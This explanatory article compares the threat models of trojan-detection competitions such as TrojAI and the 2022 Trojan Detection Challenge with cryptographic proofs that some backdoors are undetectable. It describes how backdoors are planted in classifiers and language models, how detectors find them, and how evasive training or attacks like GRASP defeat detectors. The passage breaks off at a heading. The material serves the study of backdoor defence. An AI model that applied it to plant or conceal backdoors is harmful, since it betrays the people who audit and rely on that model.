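# How the threat models of trojan detection competitions and cryptographic backdoor proofs differ

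## What a planted trojan is, and what a threat model has to specify

A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only on inputs the planter has prepared. On other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the trojan. The change to an input that activates the trojan is called the trigger. It can be a coloured patch on a photograph, a phrase in a text, or a small numerical change computed from a secret key. Trojans are a danger because many organisations hire a company to train their models, or download a finished model and adapt it. Either way, they receive a large file of numbers (the weights) that nobody can check by reading.

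Two groups of researchers have asked whether an auditor can find a trojan in such a file. Competition organisers train many models, plant trojans in some of them and ask entrants to identify those. One such competition was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes detectors that often succeeded, at least on smaller models. Cryptographers have proved that no auditor with realistic computing power can detect certain backdoors. Both results can hold because the two groups assume different things about the planter, the auditor and the models under inspection. Security researchers call such a set of assumptions a threat model.

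### A road sign and a loan

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a trojan in a classifier of US road signs. They added pictures of stop signs bearing a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, to the training set, labelled them as speed limits, and trained a network. This is data poisoning, in which the planter alters the examples and ordinary training on them produces the trojan. The network lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean signs, but it classified stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. A buyer who tests the network on his own photographs will accept it, since none of them shows the sticker. The trojan also survived some retraining. After the researchers adapted a backdoored US network to Swedish signs, it performed 25% worse on average when the sticker was in the picture.

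The standard cryptographic example comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). A hypothetical bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that decides whether to approve a loan from the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back and finds the accuracy it paid for. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it take any application and work out a few bits to change, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. It could sell this to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service. An altered application need not look odd to the bank, and the alteration may differ from one applicant to the next.

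### Trojans and adversarial examples

Both cases resemble the better-known adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. The attacker searches for the alteration after training, and nobody needs to have planted anything in the model. Gu and colleagues call adversarial examples bugs in non-malicious models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) distinguishes evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples at deployment, from poisoning attacks, which happen during training. A backdoor attack involves both stages, since someone must prepare the model and later the input.

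Planted trojans and adversarial examples can be very hard to tell apart from the outside. If a detector finds a patch that makes a sign classifier fail, the patch may be a planted trigger or an adversarial example, and some planters have used adversarial perturbations as their triggers. Reese and colleagues tried to make the two easier to distinguish by making the TrojAI models as accurate, and as robust to adversarial examples, as they reasonably could, but this helped only partly. They also found what they call natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that a model learns without anyone planting them, for example by associating cows with grassy backgrounds.

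Keyed backdoors differ more sharply from adversarial examples. Anyone can search for an adversarial example, but using the loan company's backdoor requires a secret key. The backdoor also needs a smaller change to the input. For inputs with *k* coordinates, Goldwasser and colleagues put the size of a naturally occurring adversarial change at about √*k* and that of their own at about *k*^ε, where ε is a small positive number. With 10,000 coordinates and ε at one quarter, the natural change has size 100 and the backdoor change has size 10, ignoring constants. Even if a training algorithm produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, a planter could produce a classifier that no efficient auditor can distinguish from that algorithm's output, but in which every input has a close neighbour that flips the decision. Inspecting a delivered model therefore cannot certify that it is robust, however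 good the claimed training method is.

### Six things to settle

A threat model for trojans has to settle six things, and competitions and proofs settle nearly all of them differently.

| | Sign classifier in a competition | Loan classifier in a proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the planter controls | Mostly the training examples and their labels | The whole training procedure, or only its random numbers |
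| What triggers look like | Members of a known family: polygons, colour filters, phrases | Any small change that the key holder can compute |
| What the auditor sees | The weights, plus sample models marked clean or trojaned | Answers to queries, or the full weights |
| What the auditor must output | Usually a probability that the model is trojaned | One bit: honest or backdoored |
| What counts as clean | A model that the organisers trained without poison | An output of one named training algorithm |
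| How success is scored | A ranking score over a finite set of models | The best advantage of any efficient auditor |

Gu and colleagues let their planter do almost anything, including set the weights by hand, as long as the network kept the architecture the buyer had asked for. Their experiments relied mainly on poisoned data. So did TrojAI, which excluded trojans built into the architecture on the grounds that a buyer can compare a network's structure with the published design. NIST's list of attacker capabilities separates control of the training data from control of the source code, which includes the random number generator. In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the planter runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank that demanded proof of correct training would still receive a backdoored model unless it also checked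 the randomness.

Knowing the trigger family helps an auditor a great deal. A competition entrant who expects coloured polygons can search for them, whereas the bank knows at most a limit on how far a backdoored application may differ from the original.

A threat model has to specify whether the auditor must give a verdict on the model, produce the trigger itself, or judge each input as it arrives. Reese and colleagues describe defences of each sort. Weight analysis looks for odd statistics in the parameters and returns a verdict on the model. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a candidate trigger for each class. STRIP overlays an incoming image with others and measures how uncertain the model's predictions become, on the theory that a trigger overrides whatever else is in the picture. An auditor who finds a planted trigger knows that the model has a trojan, but can also know this without being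 able to find the trigger. The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues hides a check for a valid digital signature inside the classifier. An auditor who reads the network may well notice the check and still be unable to produce an input that passes it.

In the proofs, whether a model counts as clean depends on a particular honest training procedure, which Goldwasser and colleagues write as Train, and a backdoor is undetectable only with respect to that procedure. A network with a signature checker attached may stand out among networks produced by ordinary training but not among those produced by some more unusual procedure. Competition organisers avoid the issue by recording which models they poisoned, but the unpoisoned models can still behave badly. A network that consistently confuses two signs may contain a trojan or may have trained badly, and Reese and colleagues report that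 false alarms of this kind were a problem throughout TrojAI.

TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong probabilities. Entrants spent their time calibrating probabilities, so the organisers switched to ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random trojaned model a higher score than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Cryptographers use a different measure, the distinguishing advantage, so comparing competition results with a theorem requires converting one measure to the other.

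### Whose box is white

The term "white-box" causes avoidable confusion between the two literatures. In security research it usually describes the attacker. NIST defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, architecture and training settings. Reese and colleagues use the term for an attacker who can manipulate the training data, an ability that goes beyond knowledge. Goldwasser and colleagues explain in a footnote that their "white-box" and "black-box" describe the auditor rather than the attacker.

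A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient auditor who can only query the model can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if the same holds for auditors who have the model's complete description, including its weights, which is a much stronger guarantee. NIST uses "white-box" to describe the planter's access, but in the proofs it describes the access of the auditor, who is limited only in computing time.

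### What a proof of undetectability states

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first, Backdoor, trains a classifier and returns it together with a key. The second, Activate, takes an input and the key and returns a nearby input on which the classifier gives the opposite answer. Now hand an auditor one model, which came either from Train or from Backdoor, and ask which. The auditor's distinguishing advantage is the rate at which she flags backdoored models minus the rate at which she flags clean ones:

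advantage = Pr[flag | Backdoor] − Pr[flag | Train]

An auditor who flags every model has an advantage of zero, as does one who tosses a coin. One who flags 80% of the backdoored models and 20% of the clean ones has an advantage of 0.6. The formal definition takes the absolute value of this difference, because an auditor who is reliably wrong is just as useful once the answers are reversed.

The definition depends on a security parameter *n*, which works roughly like the length of a password. An auditor is efficient if her running time grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³. An advantage is negligible if it eventually drops below one over every polynomial in *n*. For example, 2^(−*n*) is negligible, but 1/*n*³ is not, even though it is small for large *n*. Two sources of models are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient auditor has only a negligible advantage,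 although an auditor with unlimited time might still separate them perfectly.

Nobody can test every efficient auditor, including those not yet invented, so the proofs use reductions. A reduction shows how a successful auditor, if one existed, could be used as a component in an algorithm that solves a problem cryptographers believe to be infeasible. If the problem is infeasible, no such auditor can exist. With the signature backdoor, for example, anyone without the key who found an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree would have forged a digital signature. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the problem is infeasible, though much of cryptography already relies on the assumption used for signatures.

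Such theorems have two limits that matter when comparing them with competitions. First, they are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as *n* grows and do not by themselves give a figure for a network of a given size. Getting one requires choosing a value of *n* and estimating how much computation the best known attack on the underlying problem needs. Second, Goldwasser and colleagues remark that in practice the input must have more coordinates, or at least more bits, than *n*. A photograph easily meets this requirement, but a short loan form may not.

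The theorems also prove only that some undetectable backdoor exists for a given training procedure, not that all or even most backdoors for that procedure are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect data poisoning, the method used in the stop sign sticker example, to fall short of white-box undetectability because earlier researchers had built statistical tests that detect its traces.

### From advantage to ROC-AUC

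A competition detector returns a score, while a cryptographic auditor returns one bit. Flagging every model that scores above a threshold converts the score to a bit. Let *x* be the share of clean models flagged and *y* the share of trojaned models flagged. The advantage at that threshold is *y* − *x*. As the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest, the point (*x*, *y*) moves along the ROC curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve.

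Suppose the advantage is never more than *d* at any threshold. Then the curve cannot rise above the line *y* = *x* + *d*, and it cannot rise above 1 either. The line reaches 1 at *x* = 1 − *d*, so the largest possible area has a sloping part and a flat part:

AUC ≤ ∫₀^(1−*d*) (*x* + *d*) d*x* + *d* = (1 − *d*)²/2 + *d*(1 − *d*) + *d* = 1/2 + *d* − *d*²/2

The derivation comes from *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), which is about distinguishing machine-written text from human text. There, *d* is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is the best advantage any detector can achieve, efficient or not. The derivation requires only a cap on the gap at each threshold, so it also holds when the cap applies only to efficient auditors.

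Solving for *d* gives *d* ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)). A detector with an AUC of 0.92 must have an advantage of at least 1 − √0.16 = 0.60 at some threshold, such as by catching 80% of the trojaned models while flagging 20% of the clean ones. An AUC of 0.71 requires an advantage of at least 1 − √0.58, or about 0.24. If a planting method is undetectable, *d* is negligible for every efficient auditor, so no efficient detector can have an AUC more than negligibly above 0.5. An AUC of 0.92 from an efficient detector on a large and fair sample is therefore strong evidence that the planting method was not undetectable relative to the clean models in that sample.

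A score near 0.5 is much weaker evidence in the other direction. Suppose a detector ranks half of the trojaned models above all the clean ones and the other half below them all. Its AUC is exactly 0.5, yet with a high threshold it catches half of the trojans and raises no false alarms, an advantage of 0.5. Even showing that one detector has no advantage at any threshold would establish less than the theorems, which cover all efficient detectors.

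A small advantage can also grow with more samples. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues against pessimistic readings of the same bound on the grounds that a detector that sees many passages from one source can add up differences too faint to notice in a single passage. An auditor with many models from one supplier could try the same, but it would not help if the advantage were negligible, because a negligible quantity multiplied by any polynomial number of models is still negligible.

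The discussion so far treats the AUC as exactly known, but a leaderboard only estimates it. Some TrojAI test sets were tiny, such as the 12 models in the April 2024 round on language models. If six were trojaned, the AUC is computed from 36 pairs, and a detector that ranks the models at random will score 0.72 or higher about one time in eight. Ten independent random entries would produce at least one such score nearly three times in four, which matters where teams may submit repeatedly against the same hidden models. With 100 test models, as in the first image round, and an even split, the standard deviation of a random guesser's score is about 0.06. A single entry would then be unlikely to reach an AUC of 0.71 by luck, and reaching 0.92 by luck would be practically impossible.

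## The TrojAI programme: about nineteen thousand models with known trigger types

IARPA designed TrojAI around a buyer who has to decide whether to trust a finished model without seeing its training data or training run. The programme began in 2020 and sought software that could inspect such a model without human help. Reese and colleagues therefore excluded most methods for finding poisoned examples in a data set, along with anything that depended on a person looking through a model's outputs.

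NIST ran the contests, which it called rounds. Teams submitted programs, which NIST ran on hidden models using machines cut off from the internet. For each model, a program returned the probability that it contained a trojan. Withholding the models prevented anyone from identifying the trojaned ones by hand, but it also meant that teams could not monitor their software as it ran. A team could submit roughly every twelve hours.

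The organisers trained 19,264 models for the rounds and planted trojans in about half of them. The models ranged in size from malware classifiers and game-playing agents with a few layers to language models with up to nine billion parameters. The organisers left out another 28,235 models that were either not accurate enough or not needed. Most rounds had three sets of models: a public training set with labels, a hidden test set for the leaderboard, and a hidden holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set.

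The public models gave entrants a large advantage over most real buyers. In the first round, in June 2020, entrants received 1,000 labelled models, and their detectors were tested on 100. With 1,000 examples, someone can train a classifier to separate trojaned models from clean ones without any theory of what a trojan is. The organisers wanted detectors that needed fewer examples, so they cut the public sets over time. A round on sentiment classifiers in April 2021 had 48 public models and 480 test models, the first language-model round in April 2024 had 12 of each, and some later rounds supplied only one clean and one trojaned example.

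### What the organisers planted

In the early image rounds, the organisers pasted traffic signs onto street photographs, added a coloured polygon to the sign or the background, changed the label and trained a network on the resulting images. The simplest trigger made the network classify images of one class as another. A model could contain up to four such triggers, each with its own source and target class.

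Many triggers were conditional. A global trigger works on every class, so in a model with 20 classes an entrant needs 20 searches, one for each possible target. A class-conditional trigger works on only one source class, so there are 20 × 19 = 380 pairs of source and target to try. The organisers also put the polygon on images of other classes, with correct labels, so that the network learned to ignore it there. Other triggers worked only in one location, such as the lower left of the sign, or only in one colour. An entrant who reconstructed the right shape in blue would see no effect if the model responded only to red.

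Some triggers changed the colours of the whole image as a photo filter does, for example to sepia. The organisers called these Instagram triggers. They were difficult for the many detectors that search for a compact patch. In object detection, where a model draws boxes around the things it recognises, a trigger could relabel a box, move it, delete it or add a spurious one. In one example, the model finds every zebra in a photograph except the one with a patch on it.

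For text models, the triggers were single words or short phrases inserted somewhere in the input. A common idiom passes unnoticed, but an innocent user may type it and set off the trojan. That hardly ever happens with a string of random words, though a reader may notice the string. The organisers did not try a textual equivalent of the photo filter, such as a change of style across a whole passage.

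Reinforcement-learning agents learn from the rewards they collect while acting, not from a fixed data set that could be poisoned, so the organisers changed the rewards. In a game called LavaWorld, an agent has to cross a grid to a green square without stepping in lava. Its input is an array *o* of small whole numbers describing the 7 × 7 squares in front of it. The trigger replaced *o* with *ao* + *b* for constants *a* and *b*, and whenever it was present the organisers rewarded the agent for entering the lava instead of the green square. But a real-world attacker could rarely alter the signal between a sensor and a network, so later rounds used triggers that can occur in the scene itself: five lava squares in the shape of a cross, a pattern of coloured walls, or objects beside or following a simulated vehicle.

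The malware rounds needed triggers that left a working file. One set of models classified PDF documents from 135 statistics, such as the number of pages or JavaScript objects. The organisers identified the statistics that most affected a clean model's output, set between 3 and 30 of them to unusually common or rare values, and put that combination into harmless files in the training data. They left the labels correct, so checking them would have revealed no errors, but the model learned to associate the combination with harmless documents. The organisers kept only combinations that they could turn back into a valid PDF. For Android apps, they restricted the trigger to hardware and permission entries in the app's manifest. For network traffic, they restricted it to the packet's payload, leaving the headers intact.

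All these trojans are in the weights. TrojAI left out trojans in the architecture, such as a rule hidden in a custom activation function, on the grounds that a buyer can check the architecture against the published design. This is reasonable for standard architectures, which most buyers use, but less so when a supplier's design is private, because the buyer has no published design to compare it with.

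Where they had the resources, the organisers trained each model from scratch, which made weight analysis harder. When a planter fine-tunes a well-known public model, an auditor can subtract the original weights from the delivered ones and study the difference, which is small and comes entirely from the fine-tuning. Models trained from different random starts end up with very different weights, and there is no original to subtract. The organisers lacked the resources to train from scratch in the object-detection rounds and all the language-model rounds, so they fine-tuned existing models. The largest models, which are otherwise the hardest for weight analysis, therefore had original weights to compare against, unlike the early image models.

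### Weight analysis

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model on any input. In the form that most TrojAI teams used, an entrant computes summary statistics for each layer of every public model, such as the minimum, mean, spread and largest singular values (which measure how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions), and joins them into one list per model. Since the public models are labelled, the entrant can then train an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to predict from the list whether a model is trojaned. To inspect a delivered model, the detector computes the same list and feeds it to the classifier. The method is quick enough that a pipeline from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) processed all the models in the first malware round in about ten minutes.

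Researchers at the University of California, San Diego explain why planting a trojan should leave a trace in a model's weights. In many classifiers, the last layer multiplies a list of non-negative features by one row of weights for each class, and the class with the highest total wins. A global trigger has to move any image into the target class, whatever the image's other features. The target's row therefore accumulates positive weights, and its sum becomes unusually large. Suppose a model has ten classes, nine of the row sums run from 3 to 4, and the tenth is 9. Dixon's Q-test for outliers divides the gap between the extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the whole range, which gives (9 − 4)/(9 − 3) ≈ 0.83. With ten values, a result above about 0.47 indicates an outlier at the 95% level. A class-conditional trigger should leave a fainter trace, because it has to override the features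 of only one class.

Another TrojAI method uses individual weights instead of summaries. It picks the 25 most informative blocks of weights, then the 1,000 most informative weights within them, and fits a logistic regression, which tries to separate clean models from trojaned ones with a flat boundary. But the hidden units in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes where the numbers are stored but not the function the network computes. Comparing weights at the same position in two networks therefore means very little if the networks had different random starts.

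The remedy was to sort the weights within each block by size before comparing models, which discards their positions but keeps their distribution. Reese and colleagues give results for models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition in which all the models started from random weights. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on classifiers of handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on classifiers of traffic signs. On TrojAI's image round of September 2022, where the models typically started from pre-trained weights, sorting made detection worse, and for one architecture the AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.80. Positions evidently carry little or no useful information unless models share a starting point, which supports the organisers' view that training from scratch made their rounds harder. The results also show that a better choice of features could avoid part of that difficulty.

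Even when weight analysis works, it gives the buyer only a probability that the model contains a trojan, not the trigger itself, so it is hard to refute a supplier who denies planting one. An attacker who knows which statistics the detector uses can also try to adjust the weights until they look normal.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion does run the model, and tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model's responses. For an image classifier, the auditor takes some clean images *x* of one class and picks a suspected target class *t*. The unknown trigger consists of a mask *m*, which sets how strongly each pixel changes, and a pattern *p*, which sets what it changes to:

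*x′* = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *p*

The auditor starts from an arbitrary mask and pattern and adjusts both by gradient descent to make this quantity small:

average loss of the model on (*x′*, *t*) + λ · size of *m*

The first term falls as more of the altered images are classified as *t*. The second term keeps the trigger small, because a large enough mask could cover every image with a picture of the target class. The auditor then repeats the search for other classes. A planted trigger is a shortcut that the network learned thoroughly, so the search for the true target usually finds a smaller mask that causes misclassification more reliably than the masks found for other classes. The auditor flags the model on that basis.

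Running the trigger search to completion for every class takes a long time. K-Arm, a method from Purdue University, works on one class for a few steps and then moves to a class whose trigger is small or shrinking fast. It chooses partly at random so that it still searches classes whose triggers shrink slowly at first. In one TrojAI model, the trigger for the true target stayed larger than those for many other classes until the fifth pass, when it stood out. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with methods that search all classes.

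Object detection models were even slower to scan, because there are many boxes to check as well as many classes. Existing scanners would have needed about 50 hours per model on average, but the August 2022 round allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds. It drops boxes that show no sign of moving towards the target class, and it searches only for polygon triggers. It could limit the search to polygons only because the entrants knew the trigger family.

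Inversion methods also relied on the public models. SRI International, a research institute, built TopoTrigger, which favours triggers made of one connected piece and produces a varied set of candidates. A second network, trained on labelled models, predicts from the candidates' shape, colour and effect whether the model is trojaned. Its accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of labelled models.

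### The scores

Reese and colleagues report both kinds of detector for several of the later rounds. The scores below are ROC-AUC, and a dash means their list of inversion results has no entry for that round.

| Round | Public / test models | ICSI weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 120 / 120 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 / 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 (Purdue) |
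| LavaWorld, July 2023 | 238 / 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 (SRI) |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 / 240 | 0.95 | – |
| LavaWorld with random lava, August 2023 | 222 / 296 | 0.95 | 1.00 (SRI) |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 / 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 (SRI) |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 / 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 (SRI) |

Weight analysis worked best on small models. ICSI tested the effect of size and found that, with the data set and trigger type held fixed, detection got worse as the models grew. Its explanation is that a large network can spread a trojan over many tiny changes, while a small one needs fewer, bigger changes. Task difficulty also matters, because a huge network doing a simple task has many spare parameters. The trend could have other causes. A larger model yields a longer list of statistics, and a classifier needs more labelled examples to learn from a longer list.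 Architectures also differ, and trojans may be easier to detect in some than in others of the same size.

On object detection, weight analysis worked when the models under inspection closely resembled the labelled ones. The logistic-regression method had an AUC of 0.96 on the August 2022 round, which used two architectures and a single data set. Its AUC was between 0.51 and 0.56, barely above guessing, on the February 2023 round, which used more architectures and various data sets. Size does not explain the low score. ODSCAN, which looks for the trigger itself, scored 0.95 and 0.93 on the same two rounds.

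The network-traffic round was hard for both approaches. Each model classified the first 784 bytes of a session as botnet or ordinary traffic. There were only 48 labelled models, and the models could rely on irrelevant network addresses in the packet headers. A month later the organisers issued a new version with 384 labelled models and randomised addresses, which suggests that they saw problems with the first. The scores are also imprecise. If half of the 48 test models were trojaned, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.71 runs from about 0.56 to 0.86. The detectors probably did find something, but this round can't show whether the trojans were well hidden or the detectors had too little to learn from.

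The image round of December 2020 allows a cleaner comparison, because three teams applied inversion to the same 288 test models. Purdue scored 0.92, SRI 0.91 and Indiana University Bloomington 0.65, a gap too wide to be sampling error. Indiana's cross-entropy was 1.54, while answering "50%" for every model would have scored 0.69 (lower is better), so its detector was often confident and wrong. Since all three teams faced the same trojans, Indiana's 0.65 reflects its detector and is little evidence of how detectable the trojans were.

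The evaluators later combined 17 detectors that three teams had submitted to that round and tested the combination on the holdout models. It did better than the best combination from a single team, with a cross-entropy of 0.148 compared with 0.233. Five well-chosen detectors did almost as well as all 17. The teams made different mistakes, and some teams detected trojans that others missed.

The inversion scores look better than they should, partly because the list covers 17 rounds selected for acceptable results with these methods, and partly because some entries are not inversion in the strict sense. SRI's detector for game-playing agents, for example, measures how much each part of the observation affects the agent's choice of action, without reconstructing a trigger. A clean agent reacts strongly against nearby lava, and a trojaned agent reacts much less, even when no trigger is present.

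### Language models that recite their trojans

Gradient descent relies on small changes, which are possible for a pixel's colour but not for a word. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the large, discrete search space as one reason why inversion methods for images do not carry over easily to language models. Purdue's PICCOLO, which placed first in two of TrojAI's rounds on text classifiers, replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, that can change smoothly. The search produces a set of likely words, though rarely the exact phrase, and PICCOLO then tests whether the model is abnormally sensitive to any one of them. On 3,839 models its AUC was around 0.9.

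Some words look like triggers because they naturally affect a model's output. For example, "magnificent" pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive", as it should. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* therefore excludes words with a strong natural link to the suspected output before searching for triggers.

An auditor can try each class of a sign classifier in turn as the target, but a chatbot's planted output can be any text, so there is no such list to try. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) counts the unknown target among the main obstacles to inversion. Yet in TrojAI's first language-model round, in April 2024, Purdue and SRI both achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00.

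They could do this because the trojans could be recovered from the models' output. The organisers had fine-tuned the models to answer a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed response. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". These words seldom appear together in ordinary text, but they appeared repeatedly in the fine-tuning data, so the model always continued "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer". Similarly, once the model had produced the first token (a word or piece of a word) of a planted response, it produced the rest.

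SRI's detector looked for this kind of memorisation directly. It scored a sequence by comparing how likely its ending was after its beginning with how likely the same ending was in general. "Laboratory thermometer" is rare overall but nearly certain after "mercury", so the sequence gets a very high score. SRI flagged models that generated sequences with suspiciously high scores.

Purdue's detector, BAIT, uses the leak in the planted response and ignores the trigger altogether. One of the responses in its experiments was "Michael! He is the best!" BAIT would find it as follows:

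1. Take a set of ordinary prompts that have nothing to do with Michael.
2. Append one token from the vocabulary to every prompt, for example "Michael".
3. For each possible next token, average its probability over all the prompts.
4. If one token has a high average, append it too, and repeat. In practice BAIT keeps several candidates at each step, because an average over a limited number of prompts can be off.
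5. If the text goes on with high probability whatever the prompt, flag the model. Otherwise start again from another token.

In a clean model, what follows "Michael" depends on the prompt, so the averages stay low. In the trojaned model, training on the fixed response has made each of its tokens depend so strongly on the ones before it that the prompt hardly matters. BAIT's developers proved, under certain assumptions about how the planter trains the model, that the average probability of each correct next token stays above a lower bound. The auditor can therefore use the first token in place of the trigger, and can try every possible first token because the vocabulary is finite.

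BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, while five adapted search methods, which had to look for the trigger and the response at the same time, averaged 0.61. Reese and colleagues count 125 models in this experiment: 12 from TrojAI, 110 that BAIT's developers fine-tuned themselves, and three OpenAI models that the developers poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the same two scores for 153 models, so the two accounts may describe different versions of the experiment.

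The perfect score on TrojAI's own round was measured on only 12 test models, but it is unlikely to be luck. If six of the 12 were trojaned, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of putting all six on top. BAIT also scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round on its first try, without tuning. The round is a limited test, however, because both successful detectors depended on text that the models had memorised word for word, and someone planting a trojan does not have to use a fixed response.

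The organisers saw this and, in later models, kept a fixed word or phrase as the trigger but varied the response. A triggered model answered the question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for a related fictional product, often one that appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning data. Because the output is not a single fixed text, the regularity that BAIT relies on should be weak or absent, although the trigger phrase may still leak. This probably explains why Reese and colleagues can report perfect scores on language models and also call the security of such models an unsolved crisis. They point to triggers that consist of an abstract concept or the course of a conversation, and consider the usual detection methods obsolete against these.

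### How the detectors failed

Most inversion methods assume that the trigger is small and works consistently. Reese and colleagues consider this assumption the methods' main limitation, and they add the related cases of several triggers that share one target and triggers that resemble normal features of the data. The assumption fails for colour filters, which change every pixel, and for conditional triggers, which work only under certain conditions. The teams found partial solutions, such as UNICORN, which searches for the trigger along with a transformation of the image that can make a change to every pixel compact in another representation. But a planter can also adapt. TrojAI researchers built an attack, GRASP, that reshapes how the model's output changes near the trigger so that a search following the gradients no longer finds it. In their experiments, GRASP evaded gradient-based inversion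 without making the trojan less effective. TrojAI's own models mostly came from ordinary poisoning, and the organisers did not train them to defeat any particular detector.

Detectors often overfit to the public models. In the image round of February 2021, several early entries from one Purdue-led team did very well on the public models and poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next entry did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the threshold for beating the round. The evaluators also checked whether teams had cheated by submitting repeatedly to learn about the test set. This does not seem to have happened, because detectors in that round did about as well on the holdout models as on the test models.

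Detectors also transferred badly from one round to another. The evaluators took detectors from three image-classification rounds and ran each on the models of the other two. An entry that did well on the December 2020 models did poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. All three rounds had the same task, so even a modest change in the models or triggers was enough to break the detector. The Purdue-led team's later entries did transfer better. Moving between images and text was harder still, and the teams had to redesign their detectors substantially. SRI's lava detector was an encouraging exception. It kept an AUC of 0.98 on the version with random lava without any adjustment, perhaps because it depends on how an agent should evaluate lava rather than on the trigger's appearance.

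Natural trojans caused many of the false alarms. An inversion method may find a small patch that turns one class into another because the two classes look alike. Purdue's Ex-Ray tries to filter these cases out. If two people differ only in their noses, swapping the noses in their photographs turns each person into the other. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons in the network whose activations can be swapped between two classes with the same effect. It then works out which neurons the suspected trigger affects. If the two sets largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the suspected trigger as an ordinary difference between the classes and dismisses it. Adding this check improved the overall accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41% and that of another by 25%.

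Natural trojans were especially frequent in the August 2020 round, when the organisers had not yet trained the models to resist adversarial examples. Flagging a natural trojan counts as an error in the scoring, but a buyer may not consider it one, because an attacker can exploit natural trojans too.

Trojans that work only some of the time are hard to detect for a related reason. An inversion method judges a candidate trigger largely by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's intended output. ODSCAN's developers found patches with success rates above 50% in clean object detectors, while for many planted triggers their best reconstructions reached only 50–70%. Because these ranges overlap, ODSCAN also has to compare the model's confidence in each box. If an attacker plants a trigger that works half the time, even a perfect reconstruction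 will look much like a natural weakness. Such a trojan can still be useful to the attacker. Reese and colleagues cite tests from BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for trojans in language models, which showed that trojans with low success rates can still make it much easier to get a model past its safety training.

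## The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge: trojans trained to avoid detection

Unlike TrojAI's organisers, someone planting a trojan in practice might well try to hide it from particular detectors, since researchers publish most detectors. Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and others built a competition around this possibility for NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. On its website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), they asked: "How hard is it to detect hidden functionality that is trying to stay hidden?" They cited both evidence that ordinary trojans may be easy to detect and a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that some trojans are practically undetectable in simple cases.

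The prize pool was $50,000. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that 193 teams joined and 70 made submissions. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), which describes a later competition, calls participation in the 2022 challenge very limited and counts at most 18 teams in the detection task.

### Detecting and analysing trojans

The organisers trained 8,000 networks to classify small images from four standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (everyday objects in 10 and 100 classes) and GTSRB (traffic signs). In the detection track, entrants received 1,000 labelled networks to learn from, 1,000 unlabelled ones for practice and another 1,000 for the final ranking. Half of the networks contained trojans. The trigger was either a patch of random pixels or a random pattern blended into the whole image, and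 it made the network classify any image as a single target class. The organisers scored entries by ROC-AUC.

The trojans in the 2022 challenge were harder to find than those from ordinary poisoning because the organisers used evasive training. They trained each trojaned network to resemble clean networks on the properties that detectors measure. They also trained it to respond only to the exact trigger, so that an auditor could not set off the trojan with random patches.

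Two more tracks gave entrants networks that they knew were trojaned. In one, entrants had to name the target class, and the winning team was right 98.6% of the time. In the other, they had to mark the trigger's position and shape. Entries were scored by intersection over union, which is the area where the marked patch and the true patch overlap divided by the total area they cover. The best team scored 28.4%, which means that about 44% of each patch lies inside the other if the two are the same size. The best teams could therefore detect a trojan and identify its target class almost perfectly, but could locate its trigger only roughly.

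### The evasive track

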